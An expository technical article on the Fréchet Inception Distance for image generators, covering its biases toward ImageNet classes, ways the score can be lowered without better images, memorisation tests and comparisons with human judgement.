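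*Discriminator Feature-based Inference by Recycling the Discriminator of GANs* (2018) gives a rough measure of how FID responds to image distortions. When real images were shifted by random amounts, FID stayed below 2 if the exposed border was filled using "raw padding", but rose noticeably if it was filled with a mirror image. Mild fish-eye distortion also barely changed FID, but stronger distortion raised it steeply. The paper treats this tolerance as a strength because people don't mind small distortions either, which is a fair point for a score that compares sets of unrelated images.

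The usual embedding doesn't record where in the picture a pattern occurs. Charlie Nash and colleagues saw this as a weakness and proposed sFID, a variant of FID described in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021). sFID keeps this information by adding seven feature maps from a middle layer without averaging them over positions. Each map has 17 by 17 positions, which gives 2,023 numbers in total, about as many as in the usual embedding.

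### Texture and shape

People and classifiers give different weight to texture and shape when they identify objects. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They made images with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and had people and networks classify them. Among the answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 17.2% for VGG-16 and 31.2% for GoogLeNet, the forerunner of Inception-v3. If Inception-v3 has the same bias, a comparison based on its features penalizes a generator too little for getting anatomy wrong when the fur is right.

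The preference for texture comes partly from training. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that training on random crops of images increases it, while colour distortion, blur and added noise substantially reduce it.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They object that the borrowed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, that the texture filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have led them to favour shape. They removed one cue at a time from 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, instead of putting two cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

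| Alteration | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut into 9 tiles and shuffled (overall shape) | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Cut into 36 tiles and shuffled (local shape) | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Smoothed, with edges kept (texture) | 98% | 80% | 87% |

The figures are shares of the accuracy on unaltered pictures. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks rely mainly on local shape. But their texture test is rather gentle, because by their own measures a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture in place. The 80% in the last row therefore doesn't measure how the network would do without any texture. They didn't test Inception-v3, which dates from 2015, before the modern training recipe.

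The first row of the table matters more for FID than the dispute over texture does. Both people and networks could usually still name the object in a picture cut into nine shuffled tiles, though nobody would call the result a good photograph. Naming an object requires much less than judging an image, so a network can match people at naming objects and still have features that are poorly suited to judging images.

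### Which parts of a face move FID

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues looked for the regions of a generated image that have the most influence on FID. FID has no value for a single image, so they measured the effect of adding one image to a large set:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the embeddings for 50,000 real images and 49,999 generated ones, and hold them fixed.
2. Pass one more generated image through Inception-v3, add its embedding to the statistics of the generated set, and compute FID.
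3. Calculate how much FID would change with each number in the 2,048 maps of 8 by 8 that precede the averaging.
4. Weight each map by the mean of its squared derivatives, add up the weighted maps, and enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

In symbols, with A^k for the k-th map, the weight is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FID}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|^2$$

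and the heatmap is the sum of α_k A^k over all k. FID depends on each map only through its average, so the derivative is the same at all 64 positions and the weights say nothing about location. A bright area in the heatmap is a place where influential features are strongly active.

"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" uses heatmaps to show which parts of an image most influence the Fréchet Inception Distance. It applies them to images from a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ, a collection of photographs of human faces. Averaged over 50,000 generated images, the most influential areas lay outside the face. In individual images, the brightest area usually coincided with the object whose class Inception-v3 gave the highest probability, although the method doesn't use the class predictions. The benchmark version of ImageNet has no class for a person or a face, so the network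 assigned the portraits to classes such as "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard", and the heatmaps were brightest where those objects would be.

The result was different for cats. ImageNet has several cat classes, and the heatmaps for generated cat pictures mostly covered the animal, along with some background objects that resembled, for example, a washbasin.

To check their heatmap method, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues divided each image's pixels into a more influential half and a less influential half, then added the same amount of noise to one or the other. FID rose more when the noise was in the more influential half. This supports using the heatmaps to find where FID is most sensitive, but lower sensitivity to faces doesn't mean that changes to them have no effect on FID.

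If some of the real portraits show a seat belt, a generator that matches the whole distribution should draw seat belts at the same rate. But seat belts get too much weight in a score that people use to rank face generators. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues exploited this weighting to cut FID by 42% to 72% just by choosing which generated images to count.

In *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2022) looked up the five real faces nearest to one StyleGAN2-generated face in Inception's feature space. All five were adults in caps, and ImageNet has a class for a cap. With SwAV, a network trained without labels, the nearest faces were men in front of green foliage, as in the generated picture, whether or not they wore a cap. This is only one example, but it is what we would expect from the heatmaps.

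The most recent evidence comes from *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, which splits FID by direction in feature space. When Yunghee Lee and Jaeyeon Kim compared Stable Diffusion's images with the COCO photographs, the direction with the largest share of the distance ran from cluttered to simple compositions. None of their 24 photographic concepts matched the direction with the third-largest share. The weights of the classifier's last layer matched it better, and the closest classes were "Dungeness crab", "mashed potato" and "burrito". The match was loose (a cosine similarity of 0.40), and the direction accounts for only 2.5% of FID. So class-specific content does affect the score for general photographs, but in this comparison it contributed much less than composition.

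### Pictures with several objects

ImageNet gives each picture a single label, so it is unclear how well the features describe a scene with several objects. In *Investigating Object Compositionality in Generative Adversarial Networks*, van Steenkiste, Kurach and colleagues (2018) trained GANs on images that each contained exactly three handwritten digits. Their models build a picture by summing the outputs of several copies of one small generator, each with its own random input.

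The model with the lowest FID had four copies that could not coordinate with each other, so it could not reliably draw exactly three digits. If each copy independently leaves its output blank with probability p and otherwise draws a digit, the chance of exactly three digits is 4p(1 − p)³, which is at most 42% (at p = 1/4). More than half of the model's pictures would then have had the wrong number of digits.

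Van Steenkiste and colleagues found that FID differed only slightly between their models and ordinary GANs on most datasets, whereas human raters saw large differences on two of the three datasets they judged. They also found that FID can miss the number of objects in an image, and hypothesized that this is because the classifier was trained on single objects. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite this work as showing that FID focuses on only one of several objects, but van Steenkiste and colleagues did not measure that.

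### Do equal distances look equally large?

The usual evidence that distances between features match human perception is the LPIPS study by Zhang and colleagues, which used pairs of distorted image patches. Its findings don't transfer easily to FID, because LPIPS compares features position by position over several layers, while FID uses only features from one late layer, averaged over all positions. Moving a pattern within an image therefore changes the LPIPS distance but may not change FID.

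Going back to the richer features wouldn't work either, at least with FID's formula. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues put the known perceptual feature spaces at about 6 million dimensions. A covariance matrix for that many features has about 18 trillion distinct entries, compared with 2.1 million for FID, and 50,000 images are far too few to estimate it. The researchers suspect that preserving what people perceive conflicts with keeping the number of features low enough to compare distributions.

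Averaging over positions is not the whole explanation. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) used the same kind of human judgements and found that comparing averaged features agreed with people better than LPIPS's position-by-position comparison. A blurred or noisy copy of a patch keeps its layout, so averaging probably loses little in that test. It can lose more when a generator puts an eye in the wrong place.

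The same 2022 study found that classifiers' agreement with people rose with ImageNet accuracy up to a point, then fell as the classifiers improved further. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found some support for the idea that better classifiers have better features. Among networks with an AlexNet-like structure, those whose features worked better for classifying another set of photographs also agreed more with people, with a correlation of 0.64.

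There is also a more basic reason to doubt the scale of the distances. The class scores depend on the embedding only through weighted sums, so doubling one feature and halving its weight in every class changes FID but leaves the classifier's output exactly the same. In the earlier example, two coordinates each contributed 1 to an FD of 2, one through a shift of the mean and the other through a difference in spread. Doubling the coordinate with the shift raises its contribution to 4 and the total to 5. The task of naming objects doesn't determine which version is right, so the weight FID gives to one kind of difference relative to another is partly an accident of training.

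Lee, Kim and Lee measured how different kinds of image damage affect FID. They damaged the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs in four ways, at three strengths, and computed FID between the damaged and original sets.

| Damage | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 7.81 | 23.13 | 40.67 |
| Gaussian noise | 7.95 | 21.34 | 41.09 |
| Changes of colour, brightness and contrast | 17.29 | 22.93 | 28.16 |
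| 25%, 50% or 75% of the pictures replaced from other datasets | 19.64 | 50.14 | 89.63 |

Noise raised the distance about as much as blur at every strength, although Lee and colleagues considered the noise less noticeable. They judged this by looking at the pictures themselves, without a panel of raters. Adding medium noise to every photograph raised the distance slightly more than replacing a quarter of the photographs with pictures from elsewhere. The relative effects of noise and blur depend on the network: with SwAV, strong blur raised the distance about three times as much as strong noise (10.66 against 3.41).

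*HistoFID* (2026) ran the same comparison of pathology images through six feature extractors, and the raw Fréchet distances spanned a factor of about thirty. Embedding length didn't explain which extractors gave larger distances. One could divide out a difference in overall scale, but the extractors also differed in which changes they were sensitive to, and this altered the results of comparisons between patient cohorts, tissue stains and generators.

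### What the features do track

The table of damaged photographs is also good evidence for FID. Every kind of damage raised the score, and more damage always raised it further. The photographs came from ImageNet, the dataset Inception-v3 learned its features from, and the damage was mostly easy to see. Under those conditions, the features are sensitive to damage, even if they give odd weights to different kinds of it.

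Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, despite their criticisms, reach a similar view. They write that a large FID quite reliably indicates failed training, that FID is highly dependable for tracking progress during a training run, and that when adjusting a model's settings improves FID, the images generally do seem to get better. They base part of this on conversations with people who had together trained more than 10,000 generative models, which is broad experience but not a controlled test. Their main warning is about comparisons between quite different architectures or training methods, where one model may reproduce the seat belts and bow ties better than another without drawing better faces. Two snapshots of the same model are less likely to differ in that way.

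Lee and Kim's work on Stable Diffusion shows that FID can be misleading even for comparisons within one model. They generated eight sets of images for COCO captions, using between 15 and 50 sampling steps. With more steps, the images scored better on ImageReward, which is trained on human preferences, but worse on FID. About two thirds of the increase in FID lay along the direction for simple compositions. The generated images were already simpler than the COCO photographs, and extra steps widened the gap between the two averages from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations.

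FID correctly measured an increase in the pictures' distance from the reference set, but it would be wrong to interpret this as a loss of quality. The preference for simple scenes isn't an artefact of Inception-v3, because the leading direction again ran from cluttered to simple pictures when Lee and Kim repeated the analysis at 50 steps with DINOv2. This direction accounted for 14.0% of the distance.

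## Can the score improve without better images?

FID gives weight to bow ties and seat belts, which have little to do with how good a face looks, so a generator can lower its score by producing the right number of bow ties. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use the term perceptual null space for changes like this, which move the score without perceptibly changing the images.

Researchers have greatly improved the score without getting better-looking images by selecting among a generator's finished images, training a GAN against ImageNet features, or training directly on the Fréchet distance. A generator can also get an almost perfect score by returning its training images, which look good but aren't new.

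### Choosing among finished images

Suppose 10% of the real portraits show a bow tie but only 6% of the generated ones do, and one feature is 1 when there is a bow tie and 0 otherwise. The means are 0.10 and 0.06 and the standard deviations are 0.300 and 0.2375, so this feature adds 0.04² + 0.0625² ≈ 0.0055 to the Fréchet distance. Throwing away generated portraits without bow ties until 10% of those left have one brings that contribution to zero without changing any of the remaining pictures.

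Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first tried this with a StyleGAN2 model of human faces. They used Inception-v3 to find the most probable ImageNet class for each of 50,000 real photographs and counted the photographs in each class. They then drew generated faces and discarded any whose class was already full, until the counts matched. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, or 11%. It fell by 8% to 11% on generated cats, cars, places and dogs.

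A drop of this size may be too small for people to notice, so they built a stronger version that optimises the selection:

1. Generate 250,000 faces and compute their Inception embeddings f_i.
2. Give each face a weight w_i, and compute the mean and covariance of the embeddings using these weights.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise the Fréchet distance between the weighted statistics and those of the real photographs. This takes about 100,000 steps, or two days on one graphics processor.
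4. Draw 50,000 faces at random, with the weights as probabilities, and compute FID in the usual way.

The weighted mean, for example, is

$$\mu_g(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID on faces from 5.30 to 1.78 by changing which generated images they selected, without changing the generator or editing any image. To check whether the selected images were better, they also computed the Fréchet distance with ResNet-50 (another ImageNet classifier), SwAV and CLIP.

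| Images | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −37% | −13% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −42% | −9% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −33% | −10% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −38% | −17% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −17% | −6% | −5% |

A good part of the gain remains when the score is computed with the other ImageNet classifier, but little remains with networks that never learned ImageNet's classes. The researchers also saw no clear improvement in random samples. Realistic and visibly flawed faces appeared in roughly equal proportions among the 10% with the largest weights and the 10% with the smallest, so the optimiser had not simply removed the bad ones. The researchers judged the images themselves, without a panel of raters, and they allow that the images may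 have improved in some minor way.

CLIP's distance seems to respond to real improvements. When the same researchers compared two generators of visibly different quality, the distance was about 40% lower for the better one, so a change of 4% is small by comparison.

Using a different formula on the same embeddings does not prevent the score from improving without better images. When the optimiser targeted only FID, KID on faces also fell by 87.5%, and a kernel distance with a Gaussian kernel, which in theory responds to every moment, fell by 88.1%.

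Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tested which features the selection relied on. They kept only each image's N most probable classes, without the probabilities, and chose weights to match these lists between the real and generated sets. FID dropped sharply even for small N and approached the result of the full method. The effect was much weaker when they used N classes from the middle of each image's ranking instead. The Fréchet distance with CLIP barely changed in either case. Much of FID on faces therefore depends on which few ImageNet objects the classifier detects, and in what combinations.

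### Leakage from a pretrained discriminator

Researchers don't normally choose their 50,000 images this way, but ordinary training might exploit the same weakness. This is most likely in a GAN whose discriminator includes a network pretrained on ImageNet. Such a discriminator can easily detect that the generated portraits have too few seat belts, and the generator then learns to add them. Projected GANs, a design of this type that Axel Sauer and colleagues introduced in 2021, train much faster than earlier GANs and reach a much lower FID.

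Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained one of these models, Projected FastGAN, on the face photographs. Its discriminator used features from EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier. They compared it with StyleGAN2 when the two had about the same FID and similar recall. Projected FastGAN's faces had many more distortions, and its Fréchet distance in CLIP's feature space was considerably higher. A human preference study by Sauer's own group had also found that its faces were of lower quality and less varied than StyleGAN2's, even though Projected FastGAN had the better FID.

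*Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar ordering with DINOv2 embeddings. The Fréchet distance was 339.7 for a Projected GAN trained on faces and 296.9 for StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for limited data.

These comparisons don't prove that the discriminator caused the mismatch, because Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2 also have different generators. A cleaner test would train one generator with and without the pretrained network. Leakage is still a plausible explanation, because it would make the result more favourable with ImageNet features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect the same problem when people use ImageNet classifiers to filter the training data or to steer sampling. They recommend confirming any gain in FID with a network that has not learned ImageNet's classes.

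### Training on the Fréchet distance

Every step in the calculation of the Fréchet distance is differentiable, so in principle gradient descent can train a generator to reduce it. But a training step can usually compute gradients for only about a thousand images, far too few to estimate the distance reliably. *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (2026) cites two forerunners from 2020, Fréchet-GAN and FastFID, which both estimated the distance from a single batch.

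Yang and colleagues found a way around this in April 2026. Their method, FD-loss, uses a large number of recent images to estimate the statistics but computes gradients only for the current batch. It keeps a running average of the embeddings' mean μ and of M, the average product of each embedding with itself:

$$\mu^{(t)} = \beta\,\mu^{(t-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M^{(t)} = \beta\,M^{(t-1)} + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}}$$

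The program keeps running averages of the feature vector (μ) and of its outer product with itself (M), so the covariance is M − μμᵀ. At each step, the generator makes 1,024 images, the frozen feature extractor embeds them, and the program updates the averages with the new values. It then computes the Fréchet distance between these statistics and those of the real images, treating everything except the current batch as constant when it computes the gradient. If the running average of the "bow tie" feature is lower than its average over the real images, the gradient pushes the current images to raise it.

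With β = 0.999, each new batch has a weight of 0.001, and a batch from 1,000 steps earlier still has 37% of the weight of the newest one. The statistics therefore reflect more than a million images, although gradients pass through only 1,024. The averages lag behind the generator, so this works only if the generator changes slowly. The method uses only the mean and covariance of the real photographs, which Yang and colleagues compute once in advance.

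pMF-B, a generator that makes a 256-by-256 ImageNet image in one step, had an FID of 3.31 before further training on the Inception distance. Training with statistics from the current batch alone worsened it to 3.84. A queue of the 50,000 most recent embeddings lowered it to 0.89, and a running average lowered it to 0.81. A queue of 500,000 lowered it only to 1.22, because many of its embeddings came from outdated versions of the generator.

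The 50,000 real photographs in ImageNet's validation set have an FID of 1.68 against the training set. By this measure, the generated images were closer to the training photographs than the validation photographs were. With DINOv2 embeddings, however, the generated images had a Fréchet distance of 106.7, compared with 14.2 for the validation photographs.

### The FDr ratio

To put different networks on a common scale, Yang and colleagues divide the Fréchet distance by the one that real photographs get with the same network. For generated images G, training photographs T, validation photographs V and feature extractor φ,

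$$\mathrm{FDr}_\varphi(G) = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_\varphi(G,T)}{\mathrm{FD}_\varphi(V,T)}$$

Validation photographs always have a ratio of 1. The generator trained on Inception features has a ratio of 0.48 with Inception and 7.52 with DINOv2. Yang and colleagues average the ratio over six networks: Inception-v3, DINOv2, CLIP, ConvNeXt-v2 (a newer convolutional network), MAE (trained to fill in missing parts of images) and SigLIP2 (trained, like CLIP, on images and captions). They call the average FDr⁶.

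The table shows pMF-B before further training and after training on the Fréchet distance in various feature spaces. None of these versions used CLIP in training.

| Trained on the features of | FID | DINOv2 ratio | CLIP ratio | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Real validation photographs) | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (Before further training) | 3.31 | 10.13 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 7.52 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
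| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.11 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 5.30 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 4.27 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception features improved the images. All six ratios fell, and Yang and colleagues say the results look better than the original model's. But FID fell by 76% and the CLIP ratio by only 10%, so FID greatly exaggerated the gain. FID also ranked the versions badly. The generators trained on MAE or SigLIP2 had about twice the FID of the original model, yet the researchers found that they produced objects with better structure than the generator with an FID of 0.81 did.

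The damage was worse for JiT-B, which normally needs 50 steps per image. Training it on Inception features to work in a single step cut FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but raised FDr⁶ from 15.65 to 22.48. Precision and recall did not reveal the problem for pMF-B either. After longer training on Inception features, they were 0.76 and 0.67, almost the same as for the validation photographs (0.75 and 0.66).

Yang and colleagues also ran a stress test that optimised Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. The generator reached an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real validation photographs, and an FID of 2.09, better than the original model's. But its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and its FDr⁶ was 50.66.

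Training on several networks at once worked much better. The combination of SigLIP2, Inception and MAE kept FID below 1 and cut the CLIP ratio from 23.30 to 9.81, though CLIP was not used in training. With the largest pMF model and a longer run, the same combination lowered FDr⁶ from 6.87 to 1.89 and FID from 2.29 to 0.77. The improvement on networks outside the training objective is good evidence that the images themselves got better.

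The networks don't contribute equally to the FDr⁶ average. SigLIP2 and CLIP account for about two thirds of the original pMF-B's 13.70. A ratio of 2 also doesn't justify Yang and colleagues' interpretation that the images are perceptually twice as far from the training set as real photographs are, because the Fréchet distance is a squared distance and equal distances in a feature space needn't look equally large to people. They acknowledge that FDr⁶ depends on the choice of networks and still compares only means and covariances.

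The evaluation therefore also included a human study, in which seventeen participants cast 2,929 votes on pairs of image grids. Each grid contained nine images of the same ImageNet class, and participants chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. They preferred the generators trained on the three-network combination to the original versions in all three model families. They still chose real validation photographs more often than images from the strongest generator, although the generator's FID was less than half that of the photographs.

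The study supports training on several embeddings, but it didn't include the generators trained on Inception alone. The claim that those generators' images look worse than their FID suggests is based on the researchers' inspection and on results from the other networks. Participants were also asked only about fidelity, so their votes don't measure variety.

### A feature extractor that adapts

Training on more networks reduces the null space, but the generator can still exploit whatever those networks miss. In *AdvFD* (August 2026), Gao, Zhou and colleagues named this problem "Fréchet hacking" and demonstrated it. They froze pMF-B and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern was clearly visible, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. They also tracked JiT-B during FD-loss training on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception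 ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

One remedy is to add a feature extractor that keeps learning. Training alternates between updating the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance and updating the added extractor to increase it, so that the extractor learns to detect differences the frozen ones miss. This is the idea behind a GAN, with a Fréchet distance in place of the discriminator's output.

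The extra network could increase the Fréchet distance just by making its features larger, since multiplying every feature by c multiplies the distance by c². Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features, which means subtracting the mean of the real features and rescaling so that the real covariance becomes the identity matrix. A uniform change of scale then cancels out. Without whitening, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69 and its images deteriorated badly.

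They scored the results with FDr⁶ and with the average ratio for ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP, which played no part in training.

| One-step version of JiT-B | FID | FDr⁶ | Three networks not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss on SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| The same, trained for longer | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

The longer FD-loss run used as much computing time as AdvFD, so extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. AdvFD improved the larger pMF models less. On the largest model, it lowered the three-network average from 2.69 to 2.50, still well above the 1.00 for real photographs.

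### Returning the training images

A generator that stores its training set and returns it produces excellent pictures. If it returns the whole set, the mean and covariance of its features match the training set's exactly, so its FID is 0. Jiralerspong and colleagues call this model the "copycat".

A model that copies its training images can still score well when the reference is a separate test set. The copies are real photographs, so they are no farther from the test set than another sample of real photographs would be. On CIFAR-10, with DINOv2 embeddings and 10,000 test images as the reference, such a model had a lower Fréchet distance than the best generators.

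Less extreme copying can also lower the score. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) reports that, for generators of MRI scans, both FID and a kernel distance improve as the share of duplicated training images grows.

However, FID can rise when a model copies a few training images over and over, because the loss of variety changes the mean and covariance. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) trained a model on CIFAR-10 with some images duplicated many times. Of the model's 50,000 samples, 16,605 were copies, and its FID was 26.46. Without the copies, its FID was 4.70, close to the 3.90 of a control model.

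*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained a diffusion model on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and compared its samples with all 60,000 in the dataset. FID fell until the model began to reproduce its training images, then gradually rose, because copies of 16,384 images can't represent the variety of the full set. FID can therefore reveal copying when the copied images cover the reference set poorly, but not when a model copies evenly from the entire reference set, as the copycat does.

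### Feature Likelihood Divergence

Jiralerspong and colleagues designed a score that gets worse when a generator copies. Their Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) uses three sets of embeddings, from generated, training and test images:

1. Place a Gaussian on each generated image's embedding, with its own width.
2. Choose the widths that make the training images as probable as possible.
3. Take the average of the Gaussians as a density, and compute how probable the test images are under it.

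With d features, the score is

$$\mathrm{FLD} = -\frac{100}{d}\,\log p(\text{test images}) - C$$

where the constant C sets the score of an ideal generator to zero. Lower is better.

Copying training images worsens the score because it narrows the Gaussians. Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, and consider only the Gaussian centered on one generated image. The width that makes the nearest training image most probable equals the distance to that image. A new image at distance 0.5 gets a width of 0.5, and its density at a test image one unit away is about 0.11. A near-copy at distance 0.01 gets a width of 0.01, and its density at the same test image is practically zero. A generator that returns near-copies therefore makes the training images very probable and the test images very improbable.

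The generalisation gap is FLD on the training images minus FLD on the test images. A negative gap indicates overfitting. Jiralerspong and colleagues tested the gap on samples from PFGM++, a strong CIFAR-10 generator, by gradually replacing the samples with altered copies of training images. They compared it with the same difference computed with FID and with the C_T test, which checks whether generated images lie closer to the training set than test images do. They also compared it with an estimate of the share of samples that are authentic.

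Only the FLD gap consistently detected overfitting for every type of alteration, though it responded more weakly when the alterations were large. C_T worked except with the largest alterations, but only when a considerable share of the samples were copies. The FID gap was small and fluctuated.

Copying affects FLD less than this result might suggest. When Jiralerspong and colleagues varied fidelity, variety and copying together, fidelity affected the score most and copying least, except when every sample was a copy. Among six ImageNet generators, DiT-XL/2 had the best FLD (1.98) and also the most negative gap (−0.99). The generator with the worst FLD (11.55) had a gap of −0.53. Jiralerspong and colleagues defend the ordering by arguing that a generator that makes some copies is still useful if it also makes new pictures. That is reasonable for ranking image quality, but assessing privacy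 requires looking at the gap or at individual samples.

### When is closeness to the training set evidence of copying?

Another weakness of the C_T test is that a generator can fail it without seeing the training data, as *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) shows. In the paper's example, 200 training points and 200 held-out points were drawn from a 10-dimensional Gaussian, and the "generator" was a Gaussian with the same centre and 0.7 times the spread. The generator's samples lie near the middle, where data points are densest, so they are closer to the training set than typical held-out points are. The test gave a score of −9.8, which indicates strong evidence of copying. Real generators often produce too many typical images, so this could easily happen in practice.

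Majhi and Bagchi's alternative takes the generated samples as given and exchanges the labels of the real images:

1. Compute a statistic for how much more closely the samples match the training images than the held-out images.
2. Pool the training and held-out images, assign the two labels at random, and recompute the statistic. Repeat this 199 times.
3. Count how many of the 199 values are at least as large as the original, add 1 and divide by 200. The result is the p-value.

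Samples from a generator that never saw the training images should, on average, resemble them no more than they resemble the held-out images. The test is exact if the split between the two sets is random. It gave p = 0.91 on the narrow Gaussian and, with more shuffles, p = 0.0005 on a generator that copied a fifth of its samples from the training set.

The choice of statistic also matters. Majhi and Bagchi ran several tests on 24 small CIFAR-10 generators that copied almost nothing. With its usual calibration, the C_T type of test flagged 10 of them. The shuffling test flagged 7 when its statistic was the share of samples whose nearest real image was a training image. Those 7 weren't strictly errors, since an overfitted generator's samples do tend to be closer to its training images, but they weren't cases of copying. When the statistic counted only samples extremely close to a real image,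 the test flagged none. This statistic was also more sensitive, detecting ten copies planted among 500 samples in every trial, whereas the nearest-neighbour share needed about fifty.

They also trained the same small diffusion model on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images. The p-values in the table come from a related statistic, which measures how much the neighborhoods of generated and training images overlap.

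| Training images | Copies among 500 samples | Different images copied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 1,000, with three times as much training | 24 | 21 | 0.055 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

This model stopped copying once its training set reached about 1,000 images, though longer training brought some of the copying back. The threshold would probably be different for a larger network. The test also compared samples with at most 2,000 training images, so for the model trained on 50,000 it would have missed copies of the other 48,000.

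These experiments measured closeness in pixels, which finds near-exact copies but misses copies that have shifted or changed in detail. Majhi and Bagchi had this problem with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 1,826 prompts known to make it reproduce 61 particular training images. Only 39 of the resulting pictures were copies at the pixel level, though most of the others repeated the layout of the original. They therefore switched to embeddings from SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images.

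Embeddings require a different kind of control because a generated picture resembles its source partly through their shared caption. When Majhi and Bagchi ranked each source image against random images, the method wrongly reported 596 of 2,365 control images as memorised. They then compared the similarities with those for ordinary captions and their own source images. This version identified 36 of the 61 images, with at most 5% of its findings expected to be false.

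A generator trained on photographs of people can produce a new picture of someone in its training set, which a copy detector will miss. A face-matching network may recognise the person but fail if the picture is degraded. *LCMem* (2025) trains one network for both cases. It compares a sample with all 122,825 training images in 1.3 milliseconds, and it separates people in the training set from new ones with an AUC of 0.996, or 0.944 for a smaller version. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen training person higher than a randomly chosen new one.

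## Do other embeddings agree better with human judgement?

The Fréchet distance can be computed with any network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and several groups have proposed replacements for Inception-v3 that should respond less to bow ties and more to faces. To choose between networks, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from a network, and they usually use human judgement.

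According to most of the evidence, Fréchet distances computed on DINOv2 features agree with human judgement better than FID does. The size of the advantage depends on the question people were asked, and other embeddings have a weaker record.

### Real or fake?

The largest test is in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023), which collected images from 41 generators, mostly GANs and diffusion models. Of these, 13 were trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on the FFHQ face photographs and 8 on LSUN-Bedroom.

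Each participant judged images from a single generator, mixed with an equal number of real photographs from the training set. The images appeared one at a time, and the participant said whether each was real or fake. The first 40 images were practice, and the next 200 were scored. There was no time limit, and participants saw the right answer after every response. At least 25 people judged each generator, and in total 1,036 people gave more than 207,000 answers. A generator's score is the human error rate, the share of the 200 scored images that people got wrong. An error rate of 50% would mean that they were guessing.

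These are the results for ImageNet, with FIDs that Stein and colleagues computed themselves:

| Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| ADMG-ADMU | Diffusion | 4.75 | 26.9% |
| ADMG | Diffusion | 5.58 | 24.8% |
| MaskGIT | Transformer | 5.63 | 18.3% |
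| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
| RQ-Transformer | Transformer | 9.71 | 22.3% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |
| DiT-XL/2, strong guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% |

The error rates don't fall from the top of the table to the bottom, as they would if FID tracked realism. The correlation between FID and error rate is 0.37, when it should be negative, and without the strongly guided DiT it is about zero (−0.03). Each of the six sets of diffusion images fooled people more often than any of the other five sets did.

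The mismatch was larger on bedrooms. The diffusion model ADM had a human error rate of 38.7% and an FID of 2.20, while a version of Projected GAN had an error rate of 14.8% but a better FID of 1.79. Stein and colleagues conclude that Inception features put diffusion models at an unfair disadvantage. Part of the gap may instead come from leakage, because Projected GAN and StyleGAN-XL both use discriminators that contain networks pretrained on ImageNet.

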